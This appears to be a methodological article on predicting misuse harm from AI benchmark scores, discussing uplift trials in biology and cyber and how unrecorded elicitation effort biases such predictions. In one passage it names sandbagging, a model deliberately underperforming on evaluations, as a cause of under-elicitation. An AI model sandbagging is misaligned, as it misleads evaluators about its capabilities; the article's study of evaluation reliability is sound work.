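# Measuring elicitation effort in models that predict harm from AI benchmark scores

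## What is a benchmark-to-harm model, and where does elicitation come in?

A benchmark-to-harm model is a formula or curve that uses an AI system's scores on standard tests to predict how much harm people could do with it. Researchers want such models because direct evidence is slow to collect. Finding out whether a chatbot helps untrained people grow cells or assemble DNA takes a laboratory, months of work and dozens of volunteers, and a newer chatbot has usually been released by the time the results are in. Running a standard test on the newer chatbot takes far less time and effort.

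The standard tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Benchmark scores do not directly measure harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Predicting harm from a score therefore requires relating the two scales. An anchor study is an expensive, realistic study whose result fixes or checks that relation at one point.

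Many anchor studies measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. If 30% of people finish the task with the model and 20% finish it without, the uplift is a factor of 1.5. Estimating harm from uplift still relies largely on judgement. For example, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future repeat of one laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

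Elicitation first matters when the benchmark is run. In an invented example, a language model answers a hundred questions about household tax returns. It gets 60 right when it answers each one immediately without a calculator, and 80 when it has a spreadsheet, the official guidance notes and time to check its sums. The model is the same both times, but the second test uses more elicitation, which is the work people do after training to bring out what a model can do. This work can include better prompts, tools, extra computing time, fine-tuning (further training on examples), or a scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop). Elicitation effort is the resources that go into this work. A benchmark score reflects both the model and the effort, so a harm model that takes in only the score cannot separate them.

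### SaferAI's pilot and its six-step method

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, made an early attempt to turn benchmark results into probabilities in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025). "Elicitation" in that title means asking experts for probabilities, not drawing abilities out of a model. The researchers took a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a large American company, split it into six steps and quantified one of them, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at that step.

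The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles in which the player exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle's difficulty is rated by how many minutes the fastest human team took to solve it. SaferAI picked five puzzles, rated from 7 to 330 minutes. For each puzzle, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. Each expert made a first estimate alone, discussed it with a few others and then revised it. The harm model is a curve through the average estimates. To use it, one finds the hardest puzzle that a real model solves reliably and reads the probability of success off the curve.

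The answer was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. There is little good evidence for the curve. Seven experts supplied full sets of estimates, SaferAI discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, and the two discussion groups reached different views. Members of one group reasoned that many criminals have weak technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Members of the other thought real malware work was much messier than puzzles, and added that knowing how to use a model well, inside an efficient framework, is a rare skill. That last point is about elicitation, but in the pilot it appears only as lower estimates from some of the experts.

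The pilot has no term for elicitation effort. The instructions allowed the attackers to use the model in any way, as a plain chatbot or inside a scaffold. Experts asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. SaferAI noticed that the experts were answering under slightly different assumptions.

The same looseness affects where a real model sits on the curve. Murray and colleagues cite two Cybench evaluations that shared several models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. In the benchmark's own study, no model working without guidance solved a puzzle rated above 11 minutes. In a later government test with a custom scaffold, every model solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles rated up to 32 minutes, with a 100% success rate. The scaffold may not explain the whole difference, since the evaluations could have differed in other ways. The experts' final estimates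 averaged about 27% for the 7-minute puzzle and 36% for a 42-minute one, so on a straight line between them, moving from 11 to 32 minutes adds roughly five percentage points. That matters for the output because the whole uplift the pilot attributes to the models of the time is five to ten points.

In December 2025 SaferAI extended this one step to whole risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, lay out six steps:

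1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a benchmark as the indicator for each quantity that AI might change.
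5. Ask experts what value the quantity would take if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, for about five levels of difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, to get a distribution of total yearly harm.

SaferAI considered using uplift studies as the indicators in step 4 but chose benchmarks, because uplift studies are expensive and each one applies to a particular model that soon goes out of date. Expert time is also scarce. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert, so SaferAI also tried using language models as experts.

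The later method fixes one fault of the pilot by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. This sets how consistently the model must succeed, but not which tools it has, how many tokens (pieces of text) it may read and write on each attempt, or how much work goes into its prompts. None of the six steps contains a parameter for elicitation effort. Murray and colleagues write that their results assume accurate evaluations, and that if the network included an explicit probability of under-elicitation, its influence "would dominate any other parameter", because a shortfall in elicitation lowers every estimate in every scenario at once. They leave this parameter to future work, but name two possible causes of under-elicitation: too little effort by the evaluators and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

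### Forecasting uplift by regression

A second route needs fewer experts and more data. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio, U, the performance of people working with AI divided by the performance of people working alone. They then propose to predict it from benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight for how much uplift changes when that score changes. Researchers would estimate the weights from uplift studies of older models. The fitted equation would then serve as a surrogate, a cheap substitute for the human trial. For a minor new version, a developer would enter the model's scores into the equation to forecast uplift, and would run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a threshold. The predictors could differ by field, with biology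 exams used to forecast biological risk and exploit-writing tests used to forecast cyber risk.

The paper proposes the equation but does not fit it to data, and little data is available. Its table of public uplift evaluations has nine entries, four of which give no sample size. Only five entries report a ratio, and these ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5 on tasks as different as planning an attack and reconstructing a virus.

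Vaccaro and colleagues state that uplift depends on elicitation effort. They ask anyone running a study to specify in advance, and if possible vary, the participants' training with the model, the scaffold, the computing power spent on answers, any fine-tuning and the chances for users to learn by repetition. Yet the equation contains only benchmark scores, so the regression would not distinguish a study that gave people an elaborate scaffold from one that gave them a bare chat window.

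### An anchor study: novices in a wet lab

One such data point comes from the largest published trial of this kind in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on their own in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless stand-ins, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

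The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the LLM group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The LLM group had a higher success rate in cell culture (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with LLMs also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

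This result doesn't rule out uplift, because so few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its planners had expected completion rates of about 19% and 40%. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks put the uplift for a typical task at about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Anyone fitting a benchmark-to-harm model therefore first has to choose between 0.79 and 1.4, and both figures have wide margins of error.

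All participants had four hours of general training in prompting, with no examples from the study, before being assigned to groups. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the trial ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and 40% never uploaded an image. The models gave them good step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and the participants struggled to get better answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

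The benchmark scores behind the trial came about quite differently. Hong and colleagues chose the models based on their scores on three sets of biology questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the trial's authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's write-up does not give the prompts, tools or number of attempts used to get these scores.

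*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest available account of how they arise. The team, which included the Virology Capabilities Test's lead author, ran that test and several similar ones on models working alone, using "zero-shot" prompts, which present the question without any worked examples.

| | Participants in the wet-lab trial | Model-only benchmark run |
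|---|---|---|
| Who prompts the model | Novices with four hours of general training | Evaluation software with a built-in multiple-choice routine |
| Form of the exchange | Open conversation, 23 prompts a day on average | A zero-shot prompt for each question |
| Who frames the question | The novice, who may not know what to ask | The experts who wrote the benchmark |
| What counts as success | Physical samples that meet a laboratory standard | The correct set of true statements |

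Weeks of conversation with a model do not necessarily elicit more than one prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested novices and standalone models on the same questions. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them, with some participants spending up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks. But the models alone often did better still. On a molecular biology test, standalone models scored 0.492 and assisted novices 0.253. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. The study was only partly randomised, with ten participants alternating between conditions, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

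The wet-lab trial provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Participants who used LLMs more heavily did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the interval is wide enough that a sizeable effect is still possible. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate what untrained novices can get from a model, and that their own trial may understate what practised users could get, but they cannot separate these two explanations.

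Cybersecurity has a similar candidate for an anchor. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. A follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describes the uplift in RAND's earlier human study as statistically insignificant, but finds that AI as of April 2026 puts offensive cyber capabilities within much wider reach, even for people without special expertise. The follow-up studied agents, which are models that carry out a many-step task themselves, whereas the earlier participants worked with AI assistance. The models were also newer, so the change in result does not isolate the effect of elicitation. It does show how quickly an anchor can become outdated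 as a measure of what people can do with AI.

A benchmark-to-harm model has to pair a benchmark score with an uplift figure. Evaluators obtained the score with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts, while novices obtained the uplift through a chat window after an afternoon's training. The two numbers may reflect different amounts of elicitation effort, and the pilot, the six-step method and the proposed regression have no place to record either amount. When another organisation tests the next model in its own way, the predicted harm can change even if the two models are equally capable.

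## How does effort enter the model, and what goes wrong without it?

Benchmark effort and effort in the anchor study each need their own term in a benchmark-to-harm model. The first equation describes the benchmark:

Score = ability + γ·log10(benchmark effort / reference effort)

"Ability" here means the score a model gets at the reference effort, a fixed level such as 1 million tokens per attempt. When evaluators use exactly that much, the ratio of actual to reference effort is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the score equals ability. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the number of points a score gains when effort rises tenfold. If γ is 15, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 15 points, and doubling the tokens adds about 4.5. With a logarithm, each additional token adds less than the one before, but this is an approximation, since real effort curves can bend or flatten.

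The second equation describes the anchor study:

Harm = α + β·ability + δ·log10(effort in the anchor study) + error

Harm is the outcome the anchor study measures, usually uplift. α is a constant, and β is the extra harm per point of ability. δ is the extra harm when the people in the study put in ten times the effort. The error term covers everything else, including chance variation in small trials.

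Analysts usually have a score and not an ability, so they have to replace one with the other. The first equation gives ability as the score minus γ·log10(benchmark effort / reference effort). Putting that into the second gives:

Harm = α + β·score − βγ·log10(benchmark effort / reference effort) + δ·log10(effort in the anchor study) + error

The coefficient on benchmark effort is −βγ, which is negative whenever β and γ are positive. Suppose two models both score 70, one with 1 million tokens and the other with 10 million. The second needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score, so its ability is lower by γ points and its predicted harm is lower by βγ. The extra tokens change what a score of 70 implies about the model, but they don't make the model safer.

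Effort in the anchor study normally raises predicted harm (δ is positive), because people with better training, a good scaffold or more computing time should get more out of the same model. Benchmark effort lowers predicted harm at a given score. With β = 0.5 and γ = 15, a tenfold rise in benchmark effort lowers it by 7.5 points. A data set therefore needs a separate column for each kind of effort. If δ were also 7.5, and each model's benchmark and trial used equal effort, the two effects would cancel, and an analyst with a single "effort" column would find a coefficient of zero and might conclude that effort doesn't matter.

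### Three invented models

The numbers in this example are invented. Three models have each been tested on a benchmark and in an anchor study. Uplift is the difference in success rates, in percentage points, between people with and without the model. All three anchor studies used the same effort, so the δ term is constant and can be folded into α. The true relation is uplift = −5 + 0.5·ability.

| Model | Ability (score at 1M tokens) | Tokens used in the benchmark | Reported score | Uplift |
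|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 1M | 20 | 5 |
| Second | 40 | 1M | 40 | 15 |
| Third | 60 | 10M | 75 | 25 |

The third model's evaluators gave it ten times the tokens, so with γ = 15 they report a score of 75 instead of 60. An analyst who ignores effort and fits a straight line through the reported scores gets a slope of 0.355 instead of 0.5. For a fourth model that scores 70 at 1 million tokens, the fitted line predicts an uplift of 23.9 points, but the true relation gives 30.

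The analyst could not tell from the fit that the line is wrong. It accounts for about 98% of the variation in uplift and comes within two points of the uplift for each of the three models.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. According to the textbook chapter *Assessing Studies Based on Multiple Regression*, it occurs when the missing variable helps to determine the outcome and correlates with a variable in the regression. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) give the size of the bias as the product of two numbers. The first is the coefficient the missing variable would have had, which here is −7.5. The second is the slope from a regression of the missing variable on the included one, which here is 0.0194 (in logarithms of effort per point of score). Their product is −0.145, which is the gap between 0.5 and 0.355. Cinelli and Hazlett note that the formula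 holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning, so it applies here even though benchmark effort has no causal effect on harm and enters only through its effect on the score.

If the analyst adds benchmark effort as a covariate, the regression recovers the true relation, with a slope of 0.5 and an effort coefficient of −7.5. But it then has three unknowns and three data points, so it would fit any three uplift figures perfectly. If chance had lowered the third trial's result from 25 to 20, the effort coefficient would have been −12.5, implying a γ of 25, and the fit would still have been perfect.

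### Does a forecast need the right slope?

One could object that a benchmark-to-harm model exists to forecast, and its forecasts can be accurate even when its coefficients are wrong. *Assessing Studies Based on Multiple Regression* gives the example of a parent who is choosing a school district and knows class sizes but not test scores. A regression of scores on class size badly overstates the effect of smaller classes, because richer districts have both small classes and high scores. The parent can still use it to guess which districts score well, as long as the relation also holds in the districts the parent is considering.

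The objection is right when everyone tests in the same way. If all three invented models had been tested at 10 million tokens, their benchmark scores would have been 35, 55 and 75. The slope would correctly be 0.5, and the constant would account for the extra 15 points. Forecasts for a fourth model would also be correct if its evaluators used 10 million tokens. If they used 1 million, the forecast would be 7.5 points too low.

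So leaving effort out of the model is safe only while elicitation practice stays constant across organisations and over time, and an analyst who leaves it out is assuming that it does. The two Cybench evaluations that SaferAI cited are a reason to doubt that assumption, because they produced very different results for some of the same models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmark scores depend on the evaluation protocol.

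Low effort during prediction causes a separate error, even if the fitted relation is perfect. A model with an ability of 70 would score only 55 if its evaluators allowed it 100,000 tokens, and the correct equation would then predict an uplift of 22.5 instead of 30. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe this as a false negative, in which evaluators believe a model lacks a capability because they failed to elicit it. They want developers to state and justify the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and they argue that what counts as adequate depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators have to match what a malicious user could achieve. For harm by an AI system acting on its own, they would have to come close to eliciting its full capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have done this.

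### Too few anchor studies

*Assessing Studies Based on Multiple Regression* describes the choice of whether to add a covariate as a trade-off between bias and variance. Leaving out a relevant variable can bias the main coefficient, but adding another variable can make that coefficient less precise. The chapter's example had enough data to tolerate the loss of precision. Adding students' background characteristics cut the estimated effect of class size by 68% in data from 420 Californian school districts and by 60% in data from 220 Massachusetts districts, and the effect was still distinguishable from zero.

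Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of public uplift evaluations in which five entries have a usable ratio. A regression with one benchmark score, two effort terms and a constant has four unknowns, and adding a second benchmark would give it as many unknowns as there are entries.

The few existing results are also noisy. According to the textbook chapter, random error in the outcome does not bias a regression coefficient, but it makes the estimate less certain, and five data points are too few to average much of it out. Two Anthropic evaluations in the table asked people to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift ratio of 2.1 in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, but a ratio of 1.5, which was not statistically significant, in the later Claude 4 evaluation. If the task was the same, the model's ability was constant and the gap came from the participants, the effort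 or chance. The table gives no sample size for either evaluation, so it's hard to tell which.

### Effort that depends on early results

Evaluators often have good reason to adjust their effort as results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a formal procedure that concentrates computing power on the test questions and model-task pairs whose results are still most uncertain. The procedure determines how many answers to collect, and collecting more answers makes a score more precise without systematically raising it. Problems arise when evaluators adjust something that also raises the score, such as the token budget.

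Suppose a safety team only wants to know whether a model can reach 50. It tests each model at 1 million tokens and retests at 10 million if the model falls short. The three invented models would then score 35, 55 and 60, because the two weaker ones were retested with more tokens. A line fitted to those scores has a slope of 0.714, which is too steep. For a new model that scores 40 at 1 million tokens, it predicts an uplift of 7.9 instead of the correct 15.

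A team that works hardest on its most promising models produces the opposite error. In the original example, the strongest model had the largest budget and the slope was too shallow. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how a team divides its effort among models, and it can't be determined from the score alone.

Recording the effort helps a good deal. If scores had no random error, an analyst could subtract γ·log10(effort ratio) from each one and recover the true abilities, whatever rule the team had followed. But real scores vary from run to run, so a team that stops at the first score above 50 will sometimes stop on a lucky run, and the score will overstate ability even after the adjustment. Effort raises the score, and an early score determines how much more effort follows. The textbook chapter's term for this two-way causation is simultaneous causality. Its example is a government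 that pays for extra teachers in districts with poor test scores, so that class size affects scores and scores affect class size.

A related problem is which models get an anchor study. According to the textbook, choosing cases by the value of a predictor leaves fewer data but does not bias the regression, while choosing them by the outcome does bias it. A laboratory that runs human trials only on models scoring above 60 therefore does little damage, at least if the relation really is a straight line. But a laboratory that publishes only the trials with a reassuring result biases every statistical model that others fit to its data.

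### Effort that rises along with ability

Newer models tend to be more capable, and evaluators may also give them larger budgets. If capability and budget rise together closely enough, no regression can separate their effects.

In the invented example, suppose the budgets had grown steadily, from 1 million to about 3.2 million to 10 million tokens. The reported scores would be 20, 47.5 and 75, which lie on an exact straight line when plotted against the logarithm of effort. The true coefficients (0.5 for score and −7.5 for effort) would fit the uplift data perfectly, but so would 0.364 and 0, or 1 and −35. Adding more models on the same trend would not help to choose between these pairs.

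A line that ignores effort would forecast well as long as the trend continued. A model with an ability of 68, tested at about 16 million tokens, would score 86, and the line would correctly predict an uplift of 29. If the evaluators then cut their budget to 1 million tokens to save money, the same model would score 68 and the forecast would wrongly drop to 22.5. The textbook chapter warns about this failure of stability, which good past forecasts would not reveal in advance.

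An evaluator could separate the two by varying effort independently of the model, for example by choosing budgets at random or by testing old and weak models at high effort as well as new ones.

### Errors in the record of effort

Suppose an analyst does include effort, but the records are poor. Perhaps one team logged the token limit and another the tokens actually used, or someone reconstructed the figure from memory. If the errors are purely random and effort is the only predictor, the textbook chapter gives the result in a large sample:

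estimated coefficient = true coefficient × variance of true effort / (variance of true effort + variance of the recording error)

Any error makes the fraction less than 1, so the estimated coefficient shrinks towards zero. This bias is called attenuation, and collecting more data does not remove it. Because effort is in logarithms here, the variances are those of the logarithms.

In a large data set with the same spread as the three invented models, log effort would have a variance of 0.222. If the effort records are typically off by a factor of two, the errors add about 0.09 to that variance. The true variance is then 0.71 of the total, which would shrink a coefficient of −7.5 to −5.3.

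That figure is optimistic because the regression also includes the score, which is strongly correlated with effort in this example. Only the part of effort that the score does not predict helps to estimate the effort coefficient. That part has a variance of just 0.029, so the fraction falls to 0.24 and the effort coefficient becomes −1.8. The slope on the score is 0.39, compared with 0.355 without any effort covariate, so including effort records that are off by a factor of two removes only about a quarter of the bias.

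Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple case with one badly measured covariate in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*. They prove that the less reliable the covariate is, the more of the spurious association remains after adjustment. They trace the contrary result, that a moderately reliable covariate might be worse than a useless one, to an arbitrary assumption that the covariate and the main predictor are equally unreliable. A rough effort record should therefore usually be better than none in a benchmark-to-harm model. However, Keogh and White (2014) point out in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that when several predictors contain error, the bias in any one coefficient can go in either direction. Benchmark scores contain error too, especially on benchmarks with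 only a few dozen tasks.

If every organisation recorded exactly half of its true effort, each logarithm would be too low by the same 0.3, and the constant would absorb the difference. Errors do damage when they differ between organisations. The textbook chapter also describes a "best guess" case, in which the person filling in the record gives the best estimate that the available information allows. The coefficient is then less precise but still right on average in large samples. An honest estimate of last year's token use may therefore do less harm than a precise-looking number that measures something else.

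Errors related to the outcome, which Keogh and White call differential errors, are worse. The usual medical example is patients who remember their past habits differently because they have fallen ill. A developer would create the same problem if it reviewed its elicitation logs only after an alarming trial, and the resulting bias could take any form.

### γ is not a single number

γ varies between models and between benchmarks, although everything above treats it as one number. For example, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger token budget. A regression with a single effort coefficient applies the average γ to every model, so it underestimates the ability of a model that gained nothing from its extra tokens and overestimates the ability of one that gained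 a lot. If γ also tends to be larger for newer models, the error would follow a trend over time, which would look like a change in the relation between ability and harm.

### Four remedies

Analysts can allow for benchmark effort in four main ways. They differ mostly in where the information about γ comes from.

| Remedy | What it needs | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Effort as a covariate | An effort record for every score in the fit | There are dozens of anchor studies, and effort varied independently of ability |
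| Conversion to a reference effort | Separate benchmark runs at several levels of effort | γ is well measured for the models concerned, or for very similar ones |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | The same runs, plus a defensible prior for γ | γ varies, and some models have much better data than others |
| Rerunning old benchmarks at matched effort | Access to the old models and a budget for new runs | The old models are still available and will run at the chosen setting |

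**Adding effort as a covariate** is the simplest remedy, but it is also the one that anchor studies can least support. *Assessing Studies Based on Multiple Regression* advises listing the likely sources of bias before looking at the data, then keeping a questionable variable if its coefficient is statistically significant or if including it noticeably changes the main coefficient. With five studies, the significance test has almost no power, so an analyst who relied on it would nearly always drop effort. Checking for a change in the main coefficient is more useful, though a noisy covariate can also shift that coefficient by chance. The chapter also recommends publishing the results with and without the variable, which takes little extra work.

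To convert scores to a reference effort, the analyst estimates γ from benchmark runs instead of the anchor studies. If evaluators run a model on the same benchmark at 3 million and 10 million tokens, its ability stays the same, so the difference between the scores comes from effort and some run-to-run noise. Evaluators can do many of these runs because they are cheap compared with human trials. The analyst then converts every score to the reference effort and fits harm to the converted scores. In the example, the third model's score of 75 becomes 60, the slope is 0.5, and one of the three data points is left over to check the fit.

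The conversion is useful even when γ is only roughly right. If the true γ is 15 but the analyst uses 10, the converted score is 65 and the forecast for the fourth model is 27.5. If the analyst uses 20, the forecast is 33.0. Both are much closer to the true value of 30 than the 23.9 that comes from ignoring effort. The main risk is using a γ taken from a model that behaves differently. A model that would have scored 75 with or without the extra tokens has an ability of 75, and converting with a γ of 15 would wrongly lower its score to 60. Converting across a very wide range of effort is also risky, because the effort curve may not stay straight over that range.

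The method is closely related to regression calibration, which Keogh and White describe as probably the most common correction for measurement error in epidemiology. In regression calibration, researchers replace a mismeasured quantity, such as fibre intake from a food diary, with its expected value given the measurement, and then fit the main model. Keogh and White say that uncertainty in the estimated correction factor should be carried through to the final result, which widens the final interval. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that a suitable correction can remove the bias, but the corrected estimate varies more than the standard one would.

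A **hierarchical Bayesian model** does the conversion and the harm regression together. Each AI model has its own γ, and the analyst assumes that these values come from a common distribution, with a prior (a stated range of plausible values) for its average and spread. If an AI model has many benchmark runs, those runs mostly determine its γ. If it has only one, the estimate relies more on data from the other models. *Knowing When to Stop* uses the same idea, known as partial pooling, to combine test questions with uneven numbers of answers. The harm forecast then automatically includes the uncertainty in γ. If the prior for γ were 15 give or take 5, that uncertainty alone would make the forecast for the fourth model range from roughly 27.5 to 33.0.

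With so few anchor studies, the prior strongly influences the model's estimates. Groenwold, Shofty and colleagues (2018), in *Adjustment for unmeasured confounding through informative priors for the confounder-outcome relation*, used simulations to test a related use of priors: whether a prior on the coefficient of a measured covariate would reduce the bias from an unmeasured one. In one scenario, a precise and correct prior cut the bias from 0.50 to 0.38, and a vague prior left it at 0.50. In another, ordinary adjustment was already unbiased, and a precise prior centred on the true value introduced a bias of 0.23. The measured covariate had been acting as a proxy for the unmeasured one, and the prior prevented this. Benchmark effort could also act as a proxy, for example if the organisations that elicit hardest also recruit more skilled participants.

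Each of those simulated data sets had 1,000 subjects, far more data than anchor studies provide. In the real blood pressure data that Groenwold and colleagues analyzed, the coefficient for body mass index was 0.32, but the prior they borrowed from an earlier study put it at 0.77. An analyst who borrows γ from another benchmark should expect errors of that size and publish the forecast under several priors.

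The textbook chapter's first choice for dealing with errors in a predictor is to measure the predictor accurately. Evaluators can do that here by rerunning the benchmarks on the older models at the reference effort. The third model would then score 60, and evaluators would not need to know γ or assume that the effort curve is a straight line. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range, especially where safety or policy depends on the result.

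Matching effort across models is difficult in practice because developers withdraw old models, and the surviving ones may not offer the same settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared models' built-in reasoning-effort settings and found that they do not correspond across models. For example, GLM-5.2 offers only "high" and "max", while Kimi K3 has no mode without reasoning. The researchers also skipped the "max" setting on proprietary models because of its price. Matching tokens is easier than matching settings, but evaluators still have to match the scaffold, tools and prompts.

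Because few anchor studies exist, rerunning the benchmarks looks like the best choice wherever the models are still available. Where they aren't, the scores can be converted instead, ideally inside a Bayesian model so that the forecast includes the uncertainty about γ. Using effort as a covariate probably requires many more trials.

### The effort inside the anchor study

Conversion and reruns address benchmark effort but do not change δ, the effect of effort in the anchor study. Suppose the analyst has converted all three invented scores perfectly, to 20, 40 and 60, but the third trial gave its participants ten times the effort of the other two. With δ = 5, the third trial's uplift would be 30 instead of 25. The fitted slope is then 0.625, and the forecast for the fourth model is 35.4, compared with a true figure of 30 for users at the original level of effort.

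Evaluators cannot estimate δ from benchmark runs, because it concerns what people do with a model. The cleanest method is to vary effort within a trial by randomly assigning some participants to longer training or a better scaffold, which is close to what Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. Random assignment breaks any link between effort and ability, and all the participants use the same model. The difficulty is recruiting enough participants. The wet-lab trial was already too small for its main comparison, and splitting its LLM group in two to measure δ would have left about 38 people in each half.

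## Can inference compute serve as the unit of effort?

Inference compute is the computing power that a finished model uses while it works on a task. It is the easiest part of elicitation effort to measure, because evaluation software already logs most of the figures. Evaluators limit it in four ways. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on one attempt. A turn limit caps how many times the scaffold calls the model, and one turn is usually a message from the model plus the result of any tool it used. A time limit caps the elapsed time, and a cost limit caps the money spent. METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, groups money, tokens and time as "expenditure" and describes each model by a curve of score against expenditure.

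Time and token counts can rank the same models differently. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write solvers for optimisation problems. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Luna finished sooner than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but used 2.2 to 3.2 times as many tokens.

More clock time can also let an agent do work that its own token count doesn't include. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for a second model. When the researchers raised Kimi K3's limit from 45 to 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. They attribute the gain to better-judged difficulty, which an agent can only achieve by running the second model on its drafts. METR recommends counting all such costs, including the cost of running experiments.

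### What goes into a token count

Most of the tokens a model processes in a long run are repeats of earlier text. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call processes 100,000, and all hundred calls process about 5 million, although the run contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. Ten times as many turns would bring the total to about 500 million, unless the scaffold shortened the history.

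Providers cache the repeated text and charge less for reading it. Papers differ on whether to count cached input. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) counts it, and reports that an agent used 2.69 million tokens on an average task, of which 2.60 million were cached input. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) leaves it out. This choice can reverse a comparison between methods. *Stable Geometry* tests a method for compressing the agent's history, which lowers the total to 2.11 million tokens but raises the tokens other than cached input from about 0.09 million to 0.29 million. If cached input is left out, the method therefore uses about three times as many tokens as the agent did without it.

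Mixing these conventions would be a serious error in a benchmark-to-harm model. Leaving out cached input would cut the first agent's recorded effort by a factor of about 30. With the earlier example's γ of 15 points per tenfold rise in effort, this would shift the agent's adjusted score by about 22 points.

Reasoning tokens, which a model writes while thinking before it answers, cause a similar problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) records them separately and adds them to ordinary output, while Cheng and colleagues treat them as already included in output. Anyone who merges the two kinds of log without checking will count some tokens twice or omit them.

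An evaluation may also use tokens on models other than the one under test, such as a judge that marks the answers or a simulated user that talks to the agent. These tokens don't measure how much work the tested model did. The simulated user in *Ask Your Advisor* accounted for 110.6 million tokens. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares two tools for automated safety audits, Petri and SimpleAudit. Petri used about 1.7 times as many tokens as SimpleAudit in total, but SimpleAudit used about 1.9 times as many as Petri on the model being audited.

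Measuring effort by inference compute also requires a convention for counting retries. If evaluators allow 1 million tokens per attempt and credit a task when any of ten attempts succeeds, they may use up to 10 million tokens per task. Recording only the limit per attempt would then understate effort by up to a factor of ten.

Even careful token counts are not fully comparable across models, because each model family divides text into tokens in its own way. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one system and nine in another. Some logs also have gaps. Cheng and colleagues could form comparable totals for only 11 of their 12 models, because Google's tool did not show how cached text related to the rest of the input. *NatureBench* (2026) estimated the output of some models at one token per four characters of text, because the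 logged output was incomplete.

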